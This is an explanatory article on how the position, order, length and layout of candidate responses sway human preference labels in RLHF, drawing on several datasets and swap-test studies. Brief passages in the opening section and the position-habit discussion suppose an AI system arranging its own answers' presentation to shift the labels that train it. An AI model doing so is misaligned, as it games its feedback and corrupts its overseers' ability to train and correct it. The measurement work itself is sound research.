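# How the presentation of candidate responses shifts human preference labels

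## How preference labels are collected and where presentation enters

A preference label records which of two candidate answers to the same prompt a person chose. Companies that build language models collect many such labels and train their models on them. This method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), became widely known through ChatGPT, which OpenAI released at the end of 2022. It remains one of the main ways developers shape how a model writes and behaves.

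Developers want the label to depend on which answer is better, but it can also depend on where each answer sits on the screen, how long it is, whether it has headings and bullet points, and what is attached to it, such as a list of sources. Small shifts in the labels matter because developers use them to train the model. If longer answers win more often, training will tend to make the model's answers longer. A system with some control over the presentation of its own answers could therefore shift the labels that train it. The size of that shift depends on the size of each presentation effect, and researchers have measured only some of these effects.

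### From a choice to a trained model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides the process into three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow a user's questions. They then collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, a second model that scores any response. Finally, they have the language model write many answers, score these with the reward model, and adjust the language model to produce high-scoring answers more often.

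Human preference labels come from pairwise comparisons, in which an annotator sees a prompt and two responses and says which response is better. The annotator may be a contractor, a volunteer or an ordinary user of the product. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, write the resulting dataset as quadruples (x, y₁, y₂, z): the prompt, the two responses, and a label z that equals 1 if the first response won and 0 if the second did. The quadruple does not record the wording of the question the annotator was asked, the speed at which each response appeared, or any note shown beside one of them. Unless someone stores these details separately, they are not available during training.

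A preference label is a relative judgment. Lambert points out that the chosen answer need not be correct and may only be less wrong than the other. Developers prefer to collect comparisons on answers from the model they are training, or from closely related models, because models write differently and labels on text from unrelated models help less. After a round of training, the next answers that annotators compare therefore often reflect the previous round's labels.

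AI judges now supply part of this feedback. Lambert reports that their labels perform about as well as human ones in academic work, but the leading laboratories still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage.

### Where people make the choice

The most controlled setting is paid annotation through a vendor. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how NVIDIA gathered 40,476 labelled comparisons this way, from more than 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions. Three to five annotators independently rated each pair from −3 (Response 1 is much better) to +3 (Response 2 is much better), or marked it "neither response is valid", and wrote a sentence or two to justify the choice. They could use a search engine but not a language model. For each pair, NVIDIA then kept the three ratings that agreed most, discarded the pair if those three lay more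 than two points apart, and otherwise averaged them.

NVIDIA's scale has no zero, so an annotator who finds two responses equal must still choose one, and the written guidelines require them to favour the shorter. Otherwise, length should usually not count, while readable formatting, with suitable paragraphs, lists or tables, should generally count in a response's favour. NVIDIA therefore decided how some aspects of presentation should affect the labels before annotation began. Developers often then discard much of the information about how strong each preference was. Anthropic's early RLHF work used an eight-point scale but, as Lambert notes, still reduced each answer to a binary signal for the reward model. After that reduction, a slight preference, which some bold text might have produced, counts as much as a strong one.

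Public arenas rely on volunteers and give them almost no instructions. The best known is Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena. A visitor types any prompt, two anonymous models reply, and the visitor votes. Voters can also declare a tie or judge both answers below standard, according to the site's introduction from when it was called LMArena. Arena's *FAQ* says that the models' names appear only after the vote, and that votes cast with the names visible do not count towards the official rankings. Arena publishes part of the data and shares some with model providers who want to improve their systems. *compar:IA* (2026) describes a similar site that the French government runs for French-language prompts.

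Most people will have seen the third kind of interface in a chat product. ChatGPT sometimes shows two responses to a question and asks the user to pick one. In a complaint on OpenAI's forum titled *Stupid Feature*, one user quotes the wording: "Which response do you prefer? Your choice will help make ChatGPT better." The two answers that user saw were practically the same except for a capital letter at the start. On other occasions both were wrong, and the user resented having to choose. Google has a similar side-by-side vote in AI Studio, its site for developers. Under its *Feedback* policy, Google stores the prompt, the response options, the vote and technical details such as which model wrote the response, and it may use all of this to develop machine-learning technologies. Some companies use such votes only to compare versions of a model, not for training.

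Cai and Li see a trade-off in this last arrangement. Users know what they wanted from their question better than any contractor does, but nobody pays them to be careful, and the company cannot insert test questions or ask them to judge the same pair twice. The developer also has the most control over this interface, and outsiders can see the least of it. Lambert calls the design of such interfaces more an art than a science, because the effect of subtle changes on users is "not well-studied".

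### A formula with room for presentation

Reward models and arena rankings mostly rest on the same piece of statistics, the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each response a score r and turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

P(A chosen) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores give σ(0) = 0.5, an even chance. Equivalently, r_A − r_B equals the log-odds of A, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the chance that A wins to the chance that it loses. To fit a reward model, developers adjust its scores to minimize the average of −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) over all the labels.

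Presentation enters as extra terms inside the brackets:

P(A chosen) = σ(r_A − r_B + δ·s + Σ γ_f·Δf)

r_A and r_B are the quality of the two answers as annotators judge it apart from presentation. The symbol s is +1 if A appears in a given position, such as the left half of the screen, and −1 if it appears in the other, and δ is the strength of the position effect. Each f is a surface feature, a measurable property of how a response is written or laid out, such as its length or its number of bold phrases. Δf is the amount of that feature in A minus the amount in B, γ_f is the weight of one unit of it, and Σ sums the contributions of all such features. Both δ·s and γ_f·Δf are log-odds shifts, so effects from very different experiments can be expressed on one scale.

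Take a tied pair, r_A = r_B, with identical surface features and δ = 0.2. On the left, A wins with probability σ(0.2), about 55%. On the right it wins 45% of the time. The same shift does less to a pair that already has a clear winner:

| Log-odds shift in favour of A | A's chance in a tied pair | A's chance in a pair it would otherwise win 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 81.6% |
| 0.2 | 55.0% | 83.0% |
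| 0.5 | 62.2% | 86.8% |
| 1.0 | 73.1% | 91.6% |

Presentation therefore has most influence where the answers are close in quality, and two samples from the same model often are.

Carelessness has a different effect. Cai and Li give each user an attentiveness η between 0 and 1 and set the probability of a vote for A at 1/2 + η·(p − 1/2), where p is the share of people who really prefer A. If p is 70% and a user is half attentive, the probability drops to 60%. With η = 0 the vote is a coin toss. Inattention of this sort pulls every comparison towards an even split but never turns a loser into a favourite. A presentation term can: a response that deserves to lose narrowly, at −0.1 on the log-odds scale, becomes the narrow favourite with a shift of 0.2. (A bored user who always clicks on the left is not a fair coin, and belongs under δ.)

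A standard reward model takes only the prompt and the text of a response as input. Length and layout are part of that text, so when developers fit the plain formula to choices that actually follow the longer one, the model can give each response a score of r + γ_f·f instead of r. The difference between two such scores is exactly r_A − r_B + γ_f·Δf, so the model predicts the annotators' choices very well, but its measure of quality includes their preference for length. Position is not in the text, and random placement, despite its drawbacks, keeps δ from favouring any particular kind of response. If one system's answers always appeared on the left, δ would enter the scores through whatever is distinctive about that system's writing. Style control, which estimates the γ terms alongside the models' ratings, is a partial remedy for public rankings.

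### What counts as presentation

The terms in the formula look alike, but they differ in whether a good judge should ignore them. The only clear case for ignoring a term is the interface, which sets the position of each answer, the order in which the answers appear, which answer a default key accepts, and the wording of the question. Swapping the two answers on the screen does not change the quality of either, so if the swap changes the judge's choice, the reason is unrelated to quality. Wording is irrelevant only when two versions of the question mean the same thing, since "which is more helpful?" and "which is more accurate?" call for different judgments.

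*compar:IA* warns that faster responses may seem more fluent or reliable regardless of their content. Lambert mentions the opposite risk, that a quick answer can make a model seem less intelligent now that some models reason at length before they reply. An interface could hide the difference in speed by holding back the faster answer, but for a user who is waiting, speed is part of what makes an assistant good.

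Length, layout and tone are part of the response itself, which makes them harder to separate from its content. A longer answer may be padded, or it may cover a step that the shorter one left out. Hong, Lei and colleagues (2026) observe in *UXBench Pro* that, among users of a large Chinese assistant, one person may find a dense, wordy response unnecessary while another values its completeness. In their benchmark, built from conversations in which users had given negative feedback, the most common failings were excess length, misread requests and incomplete answers, which together made up 63.8% of cases. Factual errors made up 6.8%. A positive γ for length in voting data combines a preference for long text with a preference for what long text tends to contain, and only an experiment that changes the length while keeping the content fixed can separate the two.

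Annotators' own explanations also don't establish whether style influenced their labels. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), which documents an earlier dataset from NVIDIA, a language model sorted the written justifications by the factors they mentioned, and 5.9% mentioned stylistic factors. The paper presents this as a sign that the instruction to focus on substance worked. That may be right, but annotators who know that style is not supposed to count have a reason to leave it out of their justifications, whether or not it influenced them.

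Citations, scores, and rationales (reasons given for preferring a response) may also be attached to an answer or to the task, and they can improve labels. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports an experiment in which the same annotators labeled separate but similar sets of pairs under three conditions. When they saw only the conversation and the two responses, their labels raised a reward model's score by 0.4 points. When they also saw notes on the task, such as its category, how objective it was, and which qualities to look for, the gain was 1.1 points. Under the full protocol, which let them use search engines and strong language models, it was 3.2 points. These aids helped annotators judge both answers and did not argue for either, so the result gives little reason to trust a rationale that a system writes in support of its own answer.

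### Whether there was a preference to record

The formula assumes that r_A − r_B already exists in the annotator's mind before anyone asks. Psychologists and survey researchers have long disputed this. Slovic argued in 1995 that people often have no settled ranking and instead construct a preference when asked, from whichever considerations stand out at that moment. In experiments from the 1970s and 1980s that show this pattern, people chose one option over another and then rated the rejected option higher, or reacted differently to "90% survival" and "10% mortality". If annotators form preferences this way, presentation helps create the preference as well as distorting its measurement.

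Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) apply this literature to RLHF in *Position*, which appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning. The conference site lists it with an earlier subtitle that calls the measurement of human preferences "a social science problem". *Position*'s central claim is that the field should ask whether annotators' responses are preferences at all before asking how to combine them. The paper sorts the responses into four types. A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no view but replies because the task requires it. A constructed preference forms on the spot and may change with the context. A measurement artifact comes from confusion or a misread scale. A genuine preference stays stable over time and across equivalent wordings.

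To measure how common instability is, Ghafouri and colleagues found cases in two public datasets where one annotator had scored nearly the same thing twice on a 100-point scale, and counted a gap of 15 points or more as inconsistent. In PRISM, a dataset of ratings of chatbot replies, 20% of these pairs were inconsistent (136 of 683). In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is, 36% were inconsistent (240 of 673). The median PRISM annotator was inconsistent on 56% of their own pairs, compared with 20% of all pairs, which suggests that a minority who contributed many pairs were much steadier than the rest.

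One annotator scored the same exchange, "Hello" and a friendly greeting in return, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave a harm score of 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version of the same request. Of 44 inconsistent PRISM cases in which the prompt and response were identical, the researchers classed 25 as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. These proportions apply only to the inconsistent cases, not to all annotation, and they depend on the researchers' judgment of each case.

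In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the annotators also gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average than the more consistent half, and removing the most inconsistent people changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Averaging over more people does not cancel errors that tend in the same direction. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether a reward model would improve without those annotators.

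All of these figures come from scores for single items rather than choices between two responses, which limits what they imply for preference labels. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that two concrete answers side by side can be easier to judge than an abstract question, and that the preference is probably stable when one answer is clearly better. They also didn't vary layout or order. The reactor case shows only that one annotator was sensitive to the wording of the item being judged.

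The paper also fairly presents a good reply to this whole line of argument, which is that answers that vary may still rest on legitimate considerations. When someone asked a chatbot whether the rapper Kanye West was a good role model, it gave a noncommittal reply, which one annotator rated 87 on one occasion and 54 on another. The reply was both balanced and evasive, so a person who notices the balance one day and the evasion the next is responding to real features of the text both times. If an annotator picks A over B in 75% of contexts, one can treat that as a weak preference for A, equal to a score difference of 1.1, and justifiably train on it. *compar:IA* similarly argues that many of the known biases in its own votes reflect how people judge more than they reflect annotation mistakes, and that they do not invalidate the data.

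Ghafouri and colleagues accept this reading for many constructed preferences. They exclude cases where the annotator has no view at all, and variation that follows things a model should not learn, such as surface wording and presentation order. A 75% preference for A is not enough to distinguish these cases. If A appeared equally often on each side, and won every time on the left and half the time on the right, the total would also be 75%. Researchers can detect this only by recording each answer's position or showing the pair again with the positions swapped, and in most widely used preference datasets, the same person seldom judges the same output twice.

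## Side-by-side answers: what left or right, first or second, does to the choice

In some datasets, people comparing two chatbot answers side by side choose the second slightly more often than the first, by about five percentage points or less. In others, they show no preference for either position. It is uncertain whether position causes even this small gap, because researchers have mostly counted wins by position, and those counts also depend on which answers happened to appear in each position.

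### Counting wins by place

If both positions receive equally good answers and position has no effect, each should win about half the time. *HelpSteer2-Preference* reports how often each position won in NVIDIA's earlier dataset, which used the same scale with no zero. After NVIDIA averaged the annotators' scores, Response 2 won 41.6% of tasks and Response 1 won 36.5%. In the rest, the average rounded to zero. Among tasks with a winner, Response 2 therefore won 53.3%, a log-odds shift of 0.13. With about 7,100 such tasks, chance alone would produce a gap this large less than one time in a million.

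Most of the gap comes from tasks where the preference was slight. People rated Response 2 slightly better in 18.5% of tasks and Response 1 slightly better in 14.8%, which accounts for 3.7 of the 5.1 points. Stronger preferences were split almost evenly, with 23.1% for Response 2 and 21.7% for Response 1. People who could barely separate the answers may have tended to pick the one they had just read, but small differences in quality could produce the same pattern.

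The paper suggests that recency may be the cause, or that stronger models may have written more of the second responses, but it tests neither explanation. Helpfulness ratings seem to favour the stronger-model explanation, since annotators rated Response 2 higher in 39.3% of tasks and Response 1 higher in 33.9%. If the second answers really were more helpful, their position need not explain the choices. However, annotators gave these ratings with both answers in front of them, just before choosing, so recency could have raised the second answer's rating too. A better check would be to compare each model's win rate as Response 1 with its win rate as Response 2.

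A similar lean appears in *Social Arena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which used very different material. Paid annotators compared role-played replies from 15 models in invented social situations, such as an awkward reunion between two former colleagues. They could also call both replies good or both poor, and they had to justify every vote with specifics from the text. Reply B received 43.63% of the 17,676 votes and reply A received 39.23%. Excluding ties, B won 52.7%, a shift of 0.11.

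About three people judged each pair in *Social Arena*, so the votes are not independent. But even if each trio counted as one vote, the result would be three to four standard errors from an even split, which is hard to attribute to chance. Length is an unlikely cause, because the longer reply won only 51% of comparisons. *Social Arena* calls the lean a mild position effect. That may be right, but as with NVIDIA's data, better replies in position B would produce the same lean.

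On compar:IA, the French government's arena, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) found in *What Wins a Vote?* that model A won 49.94% of about 137,000 decisive votes. The margin of error is roughly a quarter of a percentage point, so a lean as large as NVIDIA's would be unmistakable. The share also stayed between 49.6% and 50.7% in each of the site's four ways of pairing models. But Zilinskas and colleagues link the even split to the "balanced construction" of the published dataset. If the people who assembled it assigned the labels A and B without regard to where the answers appeared on screen, the split would be even no matter how voters behaved. The figure is evidence about position only if model A's answer consistently appeared in the same place.

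Win shares also understate how much position matters for close pairs. Suppose every pair had a favourite that would win 80% of the time if position had no effect, and each answer was equally likely to appear in either position. A log-odds shift of 0.2 towards the second position would then give that position 53.2% of the wins, compared with 55% if every pair were evenly matched. NVIDIA's 53.3% therefore corresponds to a shift of 0.13 if all pairs were evenly matched and about 0.20 if they all had such a favourite.

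Position can influence individual voters even when the overall split is even. If half the voters lean left by 0.5 and the other half lean right by 0.5, the two groups choose the left answer in a tied pair 62% and 38% of the time, which averages to 50%. With random placement, these opposite habits act much like noise, and their effect is small: an answer that should win 80% of the time wins 79%. A system that could choose its answer's position would gain nothing by using only the average, but could gain the full 0.5 every time by using each user's habit.

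None of these counts separates the effect of screen position from the effect of reading order. People who read from left to right usually reach the left-hand answer first, so a preference for the right-hand answer could come from its position or from its being read second.

### Showing the same pair twice

A swap test shows an annotator the same pair of answers in both orders. If ties are not allowed, the annotator picks the same answer both times, the first position both times, or the second position both times. Someone choosing by coin toss will pick the first position twice in 25% of cases and the second position twice in another 25%, so inconsistency alone does not show a position effect. Evidence of a net lean comes from one position being picked twice more often than the other.

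The Bradley–Terry formula makes this exact. Let d be r_A − r_B, and let δ now favour whichever answer comes first. Write F for the probability of picking the first place both times and S for the probability of picking the second place both times. If the two choices are independent,

F = σ(d + δ) · σ(−d + δ)

S = σ(−d − δ) · σ(d − δ)

Since σ(z)/σ(−z) = e^z, dividing F by S gives e^(d+δ) · e^(−d+δ) = e^(2δ). The quality difference d cancels, so δ = ½ ln(F/S). A swap test can therefore measure the position effect without anyone knowing which answer was better, as long as researchers report both F and S.

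Koo, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators*, ran such a test on people. For each of 25 questions, they took 15 random pairs of language model answers and showed each pair in both orders. Three workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, judged all 30 pairs for each question, for a total of 75 workers and 2,250 judgments. The workers saw a reference answer and had to choose A or B. Instructions in the interface were to open A's answer before B's, so position and reading order coincided.

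On average, workers chose whichever place they favoured more both times in 20% of pairs. The paper does not give the figure for the other place, so δ is unknown, and the result is compatible with a moderate position effect or with none. δ would be 0.35 if workers chose the less favoured place twice in 10% of pairs, and zero if they did so in 20%. Indecision alone could produce the 20% that the paper reports. A worker who prefers the better answer 72% of the time and ignores place will pick the first place twice in 0.72 × 0.28, or 20%, of pairs.

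A larger test in India had a more reassuring result. *PARIKSHA* (Watts, Gumma and colleagues, 2024) compared 30 models in ten Indian languages. The annotators worked on smartphones for Karya, a data company that recruits mainly in rural and marginalized communities, and recorded a spoken reason for each choice. The researchers repeated 10% of the pairs, nearly 2,000, with the answers swapped. On average across languages, annotators gave the same verdict more than 90% of the time. Neither option won noticeably more often overall.

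But three people judged each pair in PARIKSHA, and the verdict was their majority vote, which is more consistent than one person's choice. If each annotator independently picks the better answer 87% of the time, one person will repeat their choice after a swap in only 77% of cases, while a panel of three will repeat its verdict in 91%. Many of the pairs were probably also easy to judge, since some models wrote gibberish in these languages, and annotators could declare a tie when they saw little difference. The test is good evidence that position rarely changes a panel's verdict on pairs like these, but weaker evidence about chat products, where one user chooses between two fluent answers from the same model.

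The swap test can also miss a position effect on the first judgment if an annotator recognizes the pair and repeats the earlier choice to be consistent. This could easily have happened in the study by Koo and colleagues, who gave each worker both orders within a single task of 30 pairs. Because of this memory problem, Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026) decided not to run a detailed position test on their human annotators in *FiRE*, a study of machine translation. They tested only language models, which do not remember earlier pairs unless someone includes them in the prompt, and left the human test to other researchers.

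Recording each answer's position avoids much of this difficulty, because no one has to see a pair twice. If placement is random, a company can compute how often each annotator chose the second answer across many pairs. Over 200 close pairs, an annotator with a shift of 0.5 would choose the favoured position about 62% of the time, with a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points. Checking each annotator separately would also reveal opposite habits that cancel in the total. This method can estimate the position effect, but it can't show which individual labels would have changed.

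### People and model judges

The position of a response may influence AI judges more than it influences people. Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026) seem to offer a direct comparison in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*. They gave three models from late 2025 about 27,700 pairs of responses that people had already judged, and removed questions with an objectively correct answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 preferred the second response 61.2% of the time, GPT-5.1 53.1% and Gemini 3 Flash 52.1%. The human choices were split almost exactly evenly between the first and second responses.

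The human share in that comparison can't show whether voters favored a position, because Wedgwood and colleagues randomly assigned the responses to A and B after people had voted. An answer that won on the left of the original screen was as likely to become B as A, so the human share would be near 50% even if every voter had always clicked on the left. The same randomization makes the measurement good for the models, because they saw the responses in the new order. Stronger answers were not systematically placed second, so the order itself must have caused the models' lean.

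The available win shares look like this on the common scale, with ties left out:

| Source | Who chose | Second place's share of wins | Log-odds shift towards second place |
|---|---|---|---|
| *HelpSteer2-Preference* | Paid annotators | 53.3% | 0.13 |
| *Social Arena* | Paid annotators | 52.7% | 0.11 |
| Zilinskas and colleagues | Arena volunteers | 50.1% | 0.00 |
| Wedgwood and colleagues | Gemini 3 Flash | 52.1% | 0.08 |
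| Wedgwood and colleagues | GPT-5.1 | 53.1% | 0.12 |
| Wedgwood and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61.2% | 0.46 |

Two of the three models favor one position about as much as NVIDIA's paid annotators appear to, while the third, Claude Sonnet 4.5, does so several times as much. All of these shares are far below the 82% that went to the top suggestion in Copilot Arena, which shows two code suggestions, one above the other, in a programmer's editor.

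Swap tests also show large differences between models. In the experiment by Koo and colleagues, GPT-4 chose the first answer in both orders for 17% of pairs and the last answer in both orders for 6%, compared with 38% and 3% for ChatGPT. Alpaca, a small open model, chose the last answer in both orders for 82% of pairs. The researchers compared their human workers only with Vicuna, another small model, which chose its favoured position in both orders for 32% of pairs, compared with 20% for the workers. But in PARIKSHA, a version of GPT-4 was as consistent as the human panels, at over 90%. PARIKSHA's easier pairs are a likely reason, since GPT-4 changed its choice when the order was swapped for about 23% of pairs in the test by Koo and colleagues.

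A model can choose the first and second answers equally often and still change many of its verdicts when the answers are swapped. Gao and colleagues asked seven models which of two Chinese translations of an English sentence was better, judging faithfulness, fluency and style separately. On average, the models changed about a third of these verdicts when the translations were swapped. On style, GPT-4o changed nearly half of its verdicts, and a count of wins by position would have revealed a problem because it chose the first translation 70% of the time. The same count would have missed the problem with Mistral Large, which chose the first translation 49.3% of the time and the second 49.5%, but reversed 29% of its style verdicts after a swap.

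*HelpSteer2-Preference* compares these two kinds of measure when it calls its 5.1-point gap small beside position biases of 25% to 75% in earlier model judges. The model figures come from swapping the answers, whereas the 5.1 points are a net lean in data collected without swapping. People may well be steadier than those models were, but this comparison doesn't show it.

Developers can deal with position effects more easily in a model judge than in a person. They can run every pair in both orders and discard or average the verdicts that conflict, which doubles the number of runs. They can also train on both orders, as NVIDIA did for an experimental reward model that reads both responses together and writes out which is better. Unlike a standard reward model, this kind receives the two responses in a particular order, so it could learn annotators' tendency to favor one position. NVIDIA therefore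 added a copy of each training example with the responses swapped and the label changed to match.

### Order across a session

Earlier pairs may also influence an annotator who judges dozens in a row. Beck and colleagues reported in 2024 that labels on single items depend on the order in which annotators see the items, though the effect may be weaker for pairs. If a run of terrible answers makes an annotator more generous, both answers in the next pair gain equally, and the increase cancels in r_A − r_B. A change in what the annotator values does not cancel, and an annotator who has lost patience by the fortieth pair may start to prefer the shorter answer.

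In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) let the score of a response depend on the annotator's state s, which includes mood, attention and strain, so the probability of preferring A over B becomes σ(r(A | s) − r(B | s)). A reward model then fits the average of these probabilities over the states in which annotators worked. More labels will average out the effect of states that vary independently around a stable preference, but not the effect of frequent strain that moves choices in one direction.

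Suppose, in a hypothetical case, that annotators choose a soothing answer over a more informative one 45% of the time when rested and 65% of the time when under strain. If they make 30% of their judgments under strain, they choose the soothing answer 51% of the time overall, and the reward model learns to score it higher. Randomizing which side of the screen each answer appears on doesn't prevent this, because strained annotators choose the soothing answer more often on either side. Agreement between annotators doesn't rule it out either, since people who share the same working conditions may shift together.

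Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest two ways psychological strain could affect preference data. Workers who move between labelling harmful content and comparing chatbot answers might carry strain from one task to the other, or the answers they compare might themselves be distressing. The authors acknowledge that most public evidence of such strain comes from content moderation and safety labelling, with much less from preference ranking. Preference datasets also seldom contain the information needed for a direct test. They often include timestamps, but they identify individual annotators less reliably and usually omit workload, breaks and earlier exposure to disturbing material.

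The paper offers a hypothesis, five predictions, a protocol for auditing models and a plan for a pilot study, but no measurements of annotators, so it gives no log-odds shift to compare with the figures for position. A company that already logs who judged each pair, and when, could get a first estimate by randomly assigning pairs to early and late slots and comparing the choices.

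## Copilot Arena: stacked code suggestions and a default key

Programmers using Copilot Arena, a tool that compares language models on real coding work, picked the top suggestion of the two more than four times out of five. In log-odds, this skew is more than ten times as large as those in chat comparisons.

*Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a free extension of the same name for the code editor Visual Studio Code. When a programmer pauses, the extension sends the surrounding code to two models and shows both completions in the file, one above the other. Tab accepts the top one and Shift+Tab accepts the bottom one. The programmer can also ignore both and keep typing. The extension waits for the slower model, so both completions appear at the same time, and it randomises which model goes on top. It counts each acceptance as a vote for the model that wrote the code.

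These annotators want to get on with their programming, and their votes are a by-product. Ordinary coding assistants, which show only one suggestion, also use Tab to accept it.

### The early figures

Arena published a first analysis of just over 10,000 votes from October and November 2024. Of the completions that users accepted, 82% were on top, and the median time from display to choice was 7 seconds. The analysis also gives separate figures for two models:

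| Model | Accepted when on top | Accepted when below | Log-odds on top | Log-odds below | Place shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.7% | 23.4% | 1.87 | −1.19 | 1.53 |
| Gemini Flash | 85.0% | 12.8% | 1.73 | −1.92 | 1.83 |

The percentages must leave out cases where users ignored both suggestions, since the tool had served about ten completions for every vote. To get the last column, let d be a model's quality advantage over its opponents and δ the shift due to position. The log-odds of users choosing the model are then d + δ when its suggestion is on top and d − δ when it is below, so δ is half the difference.

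A single fixed δ does not fit both models. It would give Sonnet the same lead over Flash in both slots, but Sonnet leads by 0.14 in the top slot and by 0.73 in the bottom slot.

Some of this could be chance. Arena gives no vote counts for the four percentages, though Chi and colleagues report at least 1,000 votes per model. With 500 votes in each slot, the difference between 0.14 and 0.73 would be about 2.4 standard errors. That suggests a real effect, but the evidence is weakened because Arena picked these two models out of nine, perhaps for their striking contrast, and many votes came from the same people.

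### Why the top suggestion wins

The Copilot Arena paper suggests that users were not just pressing Tab by instinct, because their median time to vote was 7 seconds, which is long enough to read the suggestions. That is probably true for short snippets, but many votes could still have been quick, and the time taken doesn't show what users were looking at. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (2026), which studies JetBrains editors, notes that developers often accept a snippet and put off checking it.

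However, a simple habit of pressing Tab doesn't explain the difference between the models. If a fixed share of votes came from people who always press Tab, and everyone else ignored position, the habitual votes would raise both models' rates in the top slot equally. Sonnet's lead would then be the same in both slots, but it was 1.7 percentage points on top and 10.6 below.

The data fit better if users accept the first suggestion they find acceptable. A user who reads from the top down would then accept the lower suggestion only when the upper one is unacceptable. Under this rule, a model's acceptance rate in the lower slot measures how often only its suggestion was acceptable, and its shortfall from 100% in the upper slot measures how often only its opponent's was. For Sonnet these figures are 23.4% and 13.3%, which leaves 63.3% of votes where both suggestions would have been acceptable.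 For Flash they are 12.8% and 15.0%, which leaves 72.2%. Because the rates in the two slots measure different things, one model's lead over the other need not be the same in both. But the rule could fit almost any pair of rates where the upper slot's is higher, so the fit is weak evidence for it.

For the rule to explain the top suggestion's 82% of votes, the two suggestions must also tend to be acceptable or unacceptable together. Users of JetBrains' editors accept about 30% of the suggestions they see. If each of two suggestions independently had a 30% chance of being acceptable, users who stopped at the first acceptable one would give the top suggestion only 59% of votes. For it to reach 82%, both suggestions would have to be acceptable in 64% of the cases that end in a vote. That is plausible, since both models are completing the same code and some completions are easy.

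Reading order might help the upper suggestion in another way, such as by making it the standard for judging the lower one. This alone is unlikely to produce a shift of 1.5, because people comparing chat answers also usually read one before the other, and they favour the second only slightly, if at all.

Chi and colleagues returned to the question in an appendix to their full paper, which covers 11,604 votes from 1,642 users. The share of votes for the top completion had risen to 86%, a log-odds shift of 1.8. Users took a median of 6 seconds to choose the top completion and 9 seconds to choose the bottom one. They took longer to choose the bottom one when the two completions were similar, but there was no such trend for the top one. Chi and colleagues conclude that users did not choose the top completion automatically, but compared the two less when they chose it. Stopping early would produce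 this pattern, but a slow Tab habit would produce roughly the same one, and the extra three seconds may just be the time it takes to read further down.

The 86% may be inflated if it counts votes on identical completions as choices of the first one. The extension displayed only one copy when two completions were identical, so users had nothing to choose between. Chi and colleagues removed identical pairs before they studied similarity, which suggests that the vote records contained some.

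The records cannot show whether users favored the upper suggestion because of its position or because Tab accepted it, since Tab always accepted the upper one. A simple experiment could separate the two effects by making Tab accept the lower suggestion for a random half of users. If the preference moved with the key, the cause would be habit or effort. If it stayed with the upper position, the cause would be reading order or early stopping, and distinguishing those would require an eye tracker. Copilot Arena's later code-editing feature showed the two suggestions side by side, again in random order, which would have made a useful comparison, but Arena's report on more than 3,000 votes from that feature gives no figures for position.

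### What randomising does to the labels

Randomising the order keeps position from favouring any model, but it does not restore the labels that users would have given without a position effect. Suppose a response is better by 0.5 on the log-odds scale, and position adds 1.5 to the log-odds of whichever response is on top. The better response wins 88% of the time when it is on top, σ(0.5 + 1.5), and 27% of the time when it is below, σ(0.5 − 1.5). If it appears equally often in each slot, it wins 57% of the time, compared with 62% if position had no effect.

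The formula for the average is ½[σ(d + δ) + σ(d − δ)]. For the same quality gap of 0.5, it gives:

| Place shift | Wins on top | Wins below | Average | Gap that the average implies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62% | 62% | 62% | 0.50 |
| 0.13 (NVIDIA's paid annotators) | 65% | 59% | 62% | 0.50 |
| 1.5 (Copilot Arena, early votes) | 88% | 27% | 57% | 0.30 |
| 1.8 (Copilot Arena, full paper) | 91% | 21% | 56% | 0.25 |

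A shift as small as the one in NVIDIA's data does almost no harm when the order is random. With a shift of 1.5, a reward model trained on the labels would learn a gap of 0.30 instead of 0.50. A developer who ignored position would need about 2.7 times as many votes to detect the difference as they would without the shift. Recording each response's position and fitting a term for it reduces this to about 1.6 times, because the developer can then compare top with top and bottom with bottom.

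Chi and colleagues recorded each completion's position but left it out of their ranking formula. Their best and worst models are 0.22 apart on the log-odds scale, while the effect of position was 1.8. With an effect that large, averaging over position shrinks small gaps to about half their size, so the real gap between best and worst may be nearer 0.45. The models' order should stay the same, because every gap shrinks. Even with the larger gap, a completion's position mattered about four times as much as whether the best or the worst model had written it.

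If placement were fixed, the slot would determine most outcomes. The better response in the example would win easily if it were always in the top slot and lose heavily if it were never there.

### What search engines learned from clicks

Search engines had this problem much earlier, because they learn from clicks on results they rank themselves. In *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback* (2005), Joachims, Granka and colleagues asked students to answer ten questions with Google while an eye tracker followed their gaze. For some students, software swapped the top two results before they reached the browser, and none of these students suspected it. Separate judges ranked the results by how promising their summaries looked.

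In the swapped group, when the more promising result was on top, students clicked only on it 15 times and only on the other result once. When it was in second place, they clicked only on it 7 times and only on the other result 10 times. *Evaluating Accuracy of Implicit Feedback in Web Search* (Joachims et al., 2007) calculates that a difference this large would arise by chance about 3 times in 1,000. In log-odds, the place shift is about 1.5, close to Copilot Arena's, but the estimate is very rough, with a standard error of nearly 0.6, because one of the four counts is a single click.

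Eye-tracking data, which Copilot Arena lacks, showed that students looked at the first and second results almost equally often but clicked on the first far more. Joachims and colleagues attribute this to trust in Google's ranking. Early stopping probably contributed too, since students had looked at the second result before only 57% of their clicks on the first. Trusting the top result was usually reasonable with Google but would be misplaced in Copilot Arena, where the order is random. Programmers may still carry over the expectation that the top item is better.

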